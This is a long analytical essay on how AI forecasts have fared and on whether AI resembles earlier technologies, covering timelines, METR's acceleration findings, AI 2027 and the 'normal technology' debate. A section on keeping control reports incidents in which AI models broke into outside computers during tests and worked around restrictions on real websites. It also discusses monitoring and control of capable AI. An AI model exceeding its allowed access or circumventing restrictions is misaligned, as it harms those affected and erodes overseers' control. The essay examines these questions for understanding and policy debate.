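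Older forecasts also look too slow. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used guesses based partly on the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when companies could afford it. Her answer was around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges her reasoning impressively correct but her date about twenty years too late. That verdict is partly a forecast, but Cotra had already moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022.

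Some forecasts expected progress too soon. Todd found company leaders a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they promise in six months tends to take six to eighteen. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code is a miss by AI Forecast Ledger's standard, but would be fairly good by Todd's if it came true a year late. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that a very fast scenario he had thought possible, in which AI could by then complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, had not happened. Progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than its historical rate, well short of what that scenario required.

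The recent errors were mostly underestimates, but the 18 months Todd scored were a period of unusually fast progress. Someone who scored only a slow period would probably find more overestimates.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The forecasts that worry people most depend on a feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. An AI that is good at AI research helps build a better one, which helps build a better one still, and if the loop is strong enough, progress becomes explosive.

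*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) argued that no AI had ever improved itself in a sustained way without people, that human researchers had thought of every major advance since 2023, and that progress was becoming more expensive. Annual spending on research and development had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the MMLU benchmark had dropped from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The paper concluded that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one.

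El Louadi asked the right question, but his two main measurements could hardly have shown progress speeding up. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. His graph of steady progress plots how much better models should have become, which he calculated from the growth in computing power using a standard formula, not from test results. Any extra progress from AI's help with research would therefore not appear in it. The sixty years are also weak evidence, because for nearly all of them no AI could do any AI research.

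A year later METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published evidence that progress had sped up at Anthropic. METR's researchers worked inside the company from August to October 2026, where they had access to test results for unreleased models and held about 15 interviews with staff. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale. According to the findings quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

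METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it. It saw no obstacle that would clearly stop progress in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

METR pointed out most of the weaknesses in its estimate. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, and the comparison years may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

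Outsiders also have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but thought publishing the evidence would give others "a roadmap". He may be right, but the public still sees only some of the reasons for the conclusion.

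El Louadi and METR contradict each other less than they appear to. His data stopped in the third quarter of 2025, just before the period of fast progress that METR reported. His denial that AI improved itself without people is also consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly assisted human researchers. But his broader conclusion that progress depends entirely on human effort and money has not held up.

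The writer Ramez Naam gives other possible reasons for Anthropic's speed-up in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The company was partly catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that a large part of the speed-up probably came from faster growth in money and other resources, though they did not determine what share was due to AI. Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, has published less on the question. When it released its model Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it reported how long a task AI could complete in its employees' real work, but only for one period, so the figures can't show whether progress is getting faster.

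### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and humanity may lose control of it. The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. In December 2025, a new model pushed them about four years later, to 2031 for AI that could do nearly all of a company's programming and 2034 for AI far beyond human ability. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 called the revised model more realistic because it included shortages of power and chips.

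Three months later the forecasters began to move back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the programming milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had been improving at software faster than the forecasters had expected. An update in August changed little.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's much-changed assessment implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 percent. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world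 and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The forecasters reached 2027 in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods have different faults, which is reassuring, but they all extend short trends and several rely on data from one company. The forecasters also say they don't yet know why their earlier model was wrong, so their forecast may be wrong again, in either direction.

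Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, shares most of the group's fears but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent. Naam objects that the trends come from tidy tests, and uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their employees' real work. By those figures, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google with an 80 percent success rate, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI after Naam's own adjustment. *AI 2027* had forecast tasks more than a hundred times as long by now.

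Some of that gap comes from how the tests measure the length of a task. They use the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. That leaves at least another factor of ten unexplained. Naam notes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so it matters less if AI performance on real work improves as fast as test scores do. He thinks performance on real work has been improving much more slowly.

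*AI 2027* therefore looks too slow on some measures and too fast on others. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Todd adds that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But AI is far behind the scenario on the length of real tasks it can complete. The speed of research bears more directly on whether progress will be explosive, but Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence about it.

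### Predictions of catastrophe

Forecasts of harm from AI are much harder to score, because few of them predict a definite event by a date that has passed. Critics often say that people in 2023 predicted extinction by 2024. A reader of the website Techdirt remembers such predictions but doesn't name anyone who made one. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, came fairly close when he said he was not sure people would "get out of this decade". His statement is hard to refute because it only expresses uncertainty, and the period it covers runs until 2030.

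Claims about particular models are easier to check. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but held back the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released the model in stages, and when it published the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was wrong, or at least too cautious, about GPT-2, but it was right about the kind of harm, since people now use much better models to write spam and run scams.

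Later proposals drew the line by the amount of computation used in training. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, collects several of them:

| Who proposed it | Threshold, in arithmetic operations | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10²³ | A ban on releasing larger models for anyone to download |
| Connor Leahy | 10²⁴ | A cap on computing power |
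| International Center for Future Generations | 10²⁵ | A ban on releasing advanced models of this size or larger for anyone to download |
| Future of Life Institute | 10²⁵ | Strict regulation |

Meta trained Llama 2, released for download in July 2023, with more than 10²³ operations, passing one of the three proposed thresholds. Developers have since passed the other two, and no catastrophe has followed. Weiss-Blatt considers the proposals ridiculous in hindsight and quotes the investor Krishnan Rohit's complaint that the line is "always just a bit higher than where we are today." If the danger is always said to lie in the next model, no outcome can count against the warning. Bertrand Russell's prediction that nuclear war would come "sooner or later" had the same fault.

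Defenders reply that most of the warnings were about later systems. Another Techdirt reader calls it a straw man to suggest that people expected disaster within twelve months. A threshold is also a precaution, and a sensible one will cover many harmless models. Weiss-Blatt writes that all the proposals claimed doom would follow beyond the threshold, but someone can want a ban at 10²³ operations while thinking that disaster at that size is unlikely. Different organisations chose the different numbers, so the list doesn't show that any one of them changed its threshold.

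The reply is more convincing for inspections than for bans. Inspecting a harmless model does little harm, whereas a ban on releasing Llama 2 would have deprived many people of a useful tool. Its safe release is evidence that a ban at 10²³ was too strict, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which can do far more. The ban's supporters would also have had good reason to raise the threshold as they learned more, just as biologists relaxed the rules on gene splicing.

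Weiss-Blatt also wrote that the panic had peaked in 2024. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear an AI takeover were more alarmed than ever, and the most extreme fears were about the next few years, where before they had been about perhaps a decade away. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among the worried, most of whom have timelines of years.

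Unlike most such warnings, Christiano's has a date, but six months without a disaster will be only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone thinks the chance of such a disaster in any half-year is either 10 percent or 1 percent, and considers the two equally likely. It would take about 23 half-years without a disaster, more than eleven years, to bring their belief in the higher figure down to 10 percent. Forecasts of capability, by contrast, can be checked against new test results every few weeks.

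### Why good forecasts of capability don't settle the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions settled by 2025 with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. People who worry about AI sometimes point out that they were right about how fast it would improve. The result is only a rough test of whether that should earn them trust about extinction, because most of the questions were not about AI.

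There is also a logical gap. A forecast that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe combines two probabilities:

P(catastrophe from advanced AI) = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

Suppose two people both give a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by 2030. One thinks a catastrophe would then be 20 percent likely, and the other thinks 0.1 percent. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are therefore 10 percent and 0.05 percent. If the AI does arrive, both estimates double but still differ by a factor of 200, so its arrival would not show which person is right about what happens next.

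Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made a similar error about a smaller harm. In 2016 he predicted that within five years computers would read scans better than radiologists, who would no longer be needed. He now says there are about a hundred approved AI systems for interpreting scans, yet radiologists are still in demand. Hinton knew much less about hospitals than about the technology. Quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he explains that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and spent all his time looking at images.

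The British air planners of 1937 made a similar mistake. Their estimate of the harm each ton of bombs would do was much further off than their estimate of the tonnage.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, applies the distinction to the economy. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, he thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd likewise counts the forecast that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now among the better ones. This is some evidence that AI's abilities take time to have large effects. It is less reassuring about an AI that acts on its own, which would not have to wait for businesses to reorganise.

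METR treated the two questions separately. On the day it reported the speed-up, it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

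Critics can also confuse the two records. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the forecasts of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock has a good point about politics: people who spent years imagining uncontrollable machines paid too little attention to what governments would do with controllable ones. But his verdict is far too sweeping when applied to forecasts of what AI would be able to do. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a forecast about AI and mathematics that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". Todd counts it as one of the few forecasts to come true.

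In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the experts gave 9 percent. Because the forecasts underestimated AI progress, a superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely because AI would stay weak for most of the century now has a reason to raise that estimate. This evidence gives no such reason to a superforecaster who expected powerful AI to arrive soon and people to keep it under control.

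## How far AI resembles the earlier technologies

Many people estimate how much harm AI might do by comparing it with an earlier technology. The comparison is useful only if the two cases share the features that decided the earlier outcome. AI and the year 2000 bug both involve computers, but the bug did little damage because very few embedded chips had the fault and programmers knew how to correct the software that did. Researchers have no agreed method for making a very capable AI do what people intend, so the bug's mild outcome is poor evidence about AI.

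The table compares AI with the earlier cases on five features that often mattered.

| Case | Largest harm people feared | Did the builders warn? | How fast did it spread? | Could it act or spread by itself? | Did smaller harms come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Mostly local | No | Over decades | No | Yes |
| Factory machines | Lasting loss of work | No, but workers and Ricardo did | Over decades | No | Yes |
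| Bombers | Social breakdown | Yes, air force planners | Over about twenty years | No | Yes, in 1917 and 1918 |
| Bomb igniting the air | Extinction | Yes | One test | Yes | No |
| Nuclear war | Social breakdown or extinction | Yes, some physicists | To nine countries in eighty years | No | Accidents and false alerts |
| Particle colliders | Extinction | Mostly no | A few machines | Yes, if strangelets existed | No |
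| Nanomachines | Extinction | Yes, Drexler, who proposed them | Nobody has built one | Yes | Unknown |
| Gene splicing | Epidemics | Yes | Over about twenty years | Yes | None known |
| CFCs | Worldwide harm to health | No, but other chemists did | Over decades | No | Yes |
| Year 2000 bug | Social breakdown | Yes, programmers | Already everywhere | No | Yes |
| AI | Everything from local harm to extinction | Yes, many | Use fast, economic effects slow so far | Increasingly | Yes for many harms, disputed for loss of control |

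Some of these entries are rough judgements. Gene splicing is probably the closest match to AI, because its inventors raised the alarm and microbes can multiply without help. However, microbes don't make plans.

### The size of the harm

At the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, the venture investor Sarah Guo dismissed fears of an AI apocalypse, saying that everything from trains to electricity was "considered the end of the world at some point". A writer who worries about AI looked for people who had believed this about those earlier technologies and found none.

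Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting of trains injured the brain and drove passengers to sudden violence. The feared harm was limited to the passengers and anyone who shared their carriage. The fear of electricity had better grounds, but the danger was also local. In 1889 a New York lineman named John Feeks died on the overhead wires in front of a crowd, and people demanded that the companies bury the wires.

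The search was informal, consisting mostly of web searches and a long exchange with a chatbot, so it can't rule out that someone once expected electricity to end the world. But its result fits Palladium's rough dating, in which the popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation arose after the First World War. The writer also covered the Large Hadron Collider, the year 2000 bug and nuclear power, and concluded that none of these scares even vaguely resembled the fear of AI.

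The best precedent for AI is the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. People who argue from past false alarms can cite it as a case where experts feared extinction and the fear proved false. However, the physicists could settle the question with a calculation, and AI researchers have no equivalent.

The same writer asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe whose date had passed. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them probably sympathetic, and nobody produced a clear example. Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 prediction of AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years can't be proved wrong before 2043, though critics had accused him of crying wolf.

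### Warnings from the builders

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had just left Google, and many other leading researchers signed it. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global response and said the alarm about AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it". The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) object in *Making AI Inevitable* that Guterres presented one side of a deep disagreement among experts as a consensus.

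The warnings have since become more frequent. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees doubted whether the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Most outsiders can't test those models, so they have to decide how much to trust the people with access to them.

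Builders know their product well but may have reasons to mislead. Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, campaigned against the alternating current that his rival George Westinghouse sold. He seems to have believed it was dangerous, but he also stood to gain. Staff at AI companies are warning about their own product, so any motive to mislead is less obvious. Marc Andreessen suggests that chief executives want regulations to keep out new competitors. This might explain some executives' warnings, but it doesn't explain warnings from employees who resign nearly as well.

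Hinton thinks optimists and pessimists about AI differ more in temperament than in technical judgement, and he attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed". If he is right, a long list of worried experts is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

### How fast AI is spreading

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for comparing AI with earlier technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform work, but over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it.

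Their main example is the electric factory. Early factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained very little. The larger gains came when they rearranged the whole building around the production line, with power wherever they needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers. This took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go through similar stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations eventually reorganise around them. Better models do little to speed up the last stage, which depends on habits, contracts and laws.

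The delay in adopting new techniques is longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A more complex tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. The tool had done well in Epic's own tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

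*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes almost all of this. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious. Doctors began asking ChatGPT for advice while hospitals were still holding meetings about sepsis software, and one study found that 76 percent of doctors did so. The share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The paper argues that AI spreads unusually easily because it can fit into a job much as a human assistant does.

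The scenario also depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few regulations and start using their own models immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals would hardly delay them.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that access to AI is a poor measure of its use. One survey had found that 76 percent of American doctors used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. In a different survey, only about 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys measured different things, so they could both be right. They also reported that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose its more powerful "thinking" models on a typical day, almost a year after those models came out.

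AI has gained users very fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that growth slowed after the first rush, with ChatGPT taking about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. The number has since grown about sixfold. Chatbots had an advantage over railways because most of their users already owned a phone or a computer.

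The economic effects have been much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, and called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Studies of employment are mixed. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

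These figures fit the comparison with electricity, but they are a weak test of it. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive changes to begin inside AI companies, so it could be right even if most offices had barely changed by now. The evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is more relevant to the dispute.

Narayanan restated the case at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, in a talk published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team had tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, might be 70 percent accurate because it always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, and a business could safely give it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably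 on 30 percent of attempts at any task, someone has to check everything it does.

Narayanan also said that AI seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science, but two months later AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematics may be a special case because a computer can check a proof, and his broader point was that AI does worse at work that is hard to check.

### Keeping control of a machine that acts

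AI agents sometimes look for a way around an obstacle. A fire or a microbe can spread without help but doesn't do this, and a locomotive or a bomb does nothing until somebody operates it. The two sides disagree most about how much this difference matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capabilities from its power to change the world. They expect capabilities to keep growing and want to limit power. Developers can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and build in automatic shut-offs. They can also give it access only to the files it needs and make its actions reversible. People would not have to approve every step. If they did, they would in practice approve steps without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that supervising AI will become a growing part of many jobs, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

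Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will usually want to keep AI under control, because an AI that makes expensive mistakes is bad for business. Waymo, which has been cautious, has done best among makers of self-driving cars. Uber, whose self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell it, and Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence. But in other industries, such as steamboats and meatpacking, competition made safety worse until regulators intervened. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it needs separate study. This is a large gap, since armed forces are among the most important users of AI in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

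Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people who have AI to help them. They predict that it won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of AI's ability should lie near that of humans. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's view to seeing the fastest person run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster.

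The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring are useful while AI is about as capable as people, mainly because they gain time. For later systems, it compares ordinary computer security with espionage. An office can stop common criminals with good passwords and a spam filter, without worrying that the filter is working for the enemy, but a spy agency has to ask whether its own staff are secretly disloyal, however good its locks are. On this view, a far more capable AI would be like a disloyal member of staff, so developers have to make sure it doesn't want to harm people in the first place.

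Some evidence now comes from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes several cases in which the company's models broke into outside computers during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. The next month, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when they should have stopped.

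Both sides can cite these incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule of giving a system only the access it needs would have kept the test machines off the internet, so the September cases look partly like ordinary carelessness. But unlike a badly maintained locomotive, the AI found another route when it was blocked. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the September cases and called the effects of the October ones minimal. The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI already does things nobody asked for, but weak evidence that it will deceive its makers.

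Narayanan and Kapoor think that even an AI that improved itself would run into limits outside the laboratory, such as the 10 to 15 years of clinical trials a new medicine can need. But they admit in a footnote to their 2025 reply that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself. In 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

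Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that slow adoption offers no protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to reorganise. They want governments to strengthen defences across society, and they doubt that anyone could stop dangerous AI from spreading. AI has no equivalent to the hard-to-get enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, and they think rival countries can match the best models within months. They think controls on exporting advanced chips help a little but are much less effective at keeping dangerous abilities out of reach.

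AI may lack the main physical barrier that has kept nuclear weapons to nine countries. Thompson is more worried about this than Kapoor and Narayanan are. He thinks extraordinary measures, such as laws that stop companies from selling a model, are justified because AI's dangers can surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such measures are likely to fail and restrict people who have done no harm.

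### Learning from small failures

Railways became safer because accidents killed only some people, and others could improve the signals afterwards. If AI fails in the same way, people should have plenty of chances to learn. RAND (2026), an American research institute, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies put AI agents into more systems. Some learning has already happened. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the incidents on real websites.

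People disagree about whether a small loss of control would come before a permanent one. Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of permanent loss "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They think nuclear war is different, because more observation would not remove the uncertainty.

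The AI Futures Project considers this distinction incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about the chance of a nuclear war before 2050. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a quarter of them put it below 16 percent and another quarter put it above 40 percent. For both AI and nuclear war, facts that nobody knows yet could change the estimates.

The AI Futures Project also cites a debate that the economist Tyler Cowen described on 3 March 2020. "Growthers" saw how quickly the new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan and correctly expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that the world seldom changes very quickly and that the worst scenarios relied on unproven assumptions. The project accepts that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argues that people who are very unsure about a danger should not act as if they were safe.

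Cowen's example also shows how much a base rate depends on the choice of reference class. The base-raters compared March 2020 with ordinary months. If they had compared it with earlier outbreaks of infectious viruses that had already escaped containment, the base rate would have given them much more reason to worry.

### What people assume about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is more about how history works than about computers. People who are confident that it will, whom they call strong transformationalists, assume that technology has a direction and that its progress speeds up in a regular way.

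The assumption that technological progress will stay exponential is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He later extended it to human thought, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Ray Kurzweil's version is more careful, accepting that each technology eventually levels off but arguing that a new one always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. He traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

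Nick Bostrom has written that superintelligence will arrive only if it is technically possible and current trends continue, and that both conditions are likely but neither is certain. Fisher and Severini think that anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has a great deal to prove. They add that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because people who are sure that somebody will build such a machine have a reason to build it first.

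This criticism is strongest against forecasts that look decades ahead. It is weaker against a forecast for 2027, which new test results can soon refute. Sceptics also make assumptions about history. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades because those of electricity and computers did, and they call their position a worldview.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) is a close reading of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two large databases in September 2024. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that an uncontrollable AI would depend on. Many treated AI as a rival to humans that simply grows more capable, and some assumed that machines would become conscious. Others gave precise probabilities for events whose likelihood nobody knows how to calculate, which made their guesses seem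 scientific.

The complaint about missing conditions is fair, because a forecast that ignores the supply of chips can easily predict too early a date. But it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. The review also left out blogs and books, where much of this debate takes place, and its search came before *AI 2027*, whose model later included shortages of power and chips. The review is also careless in places, as when it says that Andreessen helped to bring existential risk into American policymaking, although he ridicules the idea.

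### Disagreements about facts and about the reference class

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers can measure, such as how many hours people spend using AI and for what, whether it becomes reliable enough to work without supervision, whether it is speeding up AI research, and whether limits on its access still hold as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections is also easy to check, since AI systems and teams of people can forecast the same elections. Better measurement would help with Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the two sides can't even agree about the present.

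Other disputes are about which reference class to use for AI. AI belongs with electricity if the class is technologies with many uses, with nuclear weapons if it is technologies that could kill billions, and with microbes if it is things that can spread by themselves. More data on ChatGPT's users would not show which class to choose. *AI is not normal technology* makes this point, objecting that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from "impacts arrive gradually" that AI is like the earlier technologies. Something quite new could also have gradual effects at first.

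How much to trust AI developers depends partly on what their staff know, since they may have seen test results that the public has not. It also depends on whether the developers are more like the physicists of 1942 or like Edison.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI risk because, they say, it has no useful reference class. This seems to conflict with their reliance on electricity as a historical comparison. They could answer that the history of electricity explains how businesses adopt a new machine, and that businesses still work in much the same way. That answer is good for productivity and jobs but much less convincing for loss of control, which would depend on how the AI itself behaved, and the history of electric motors provides no evidence about that.
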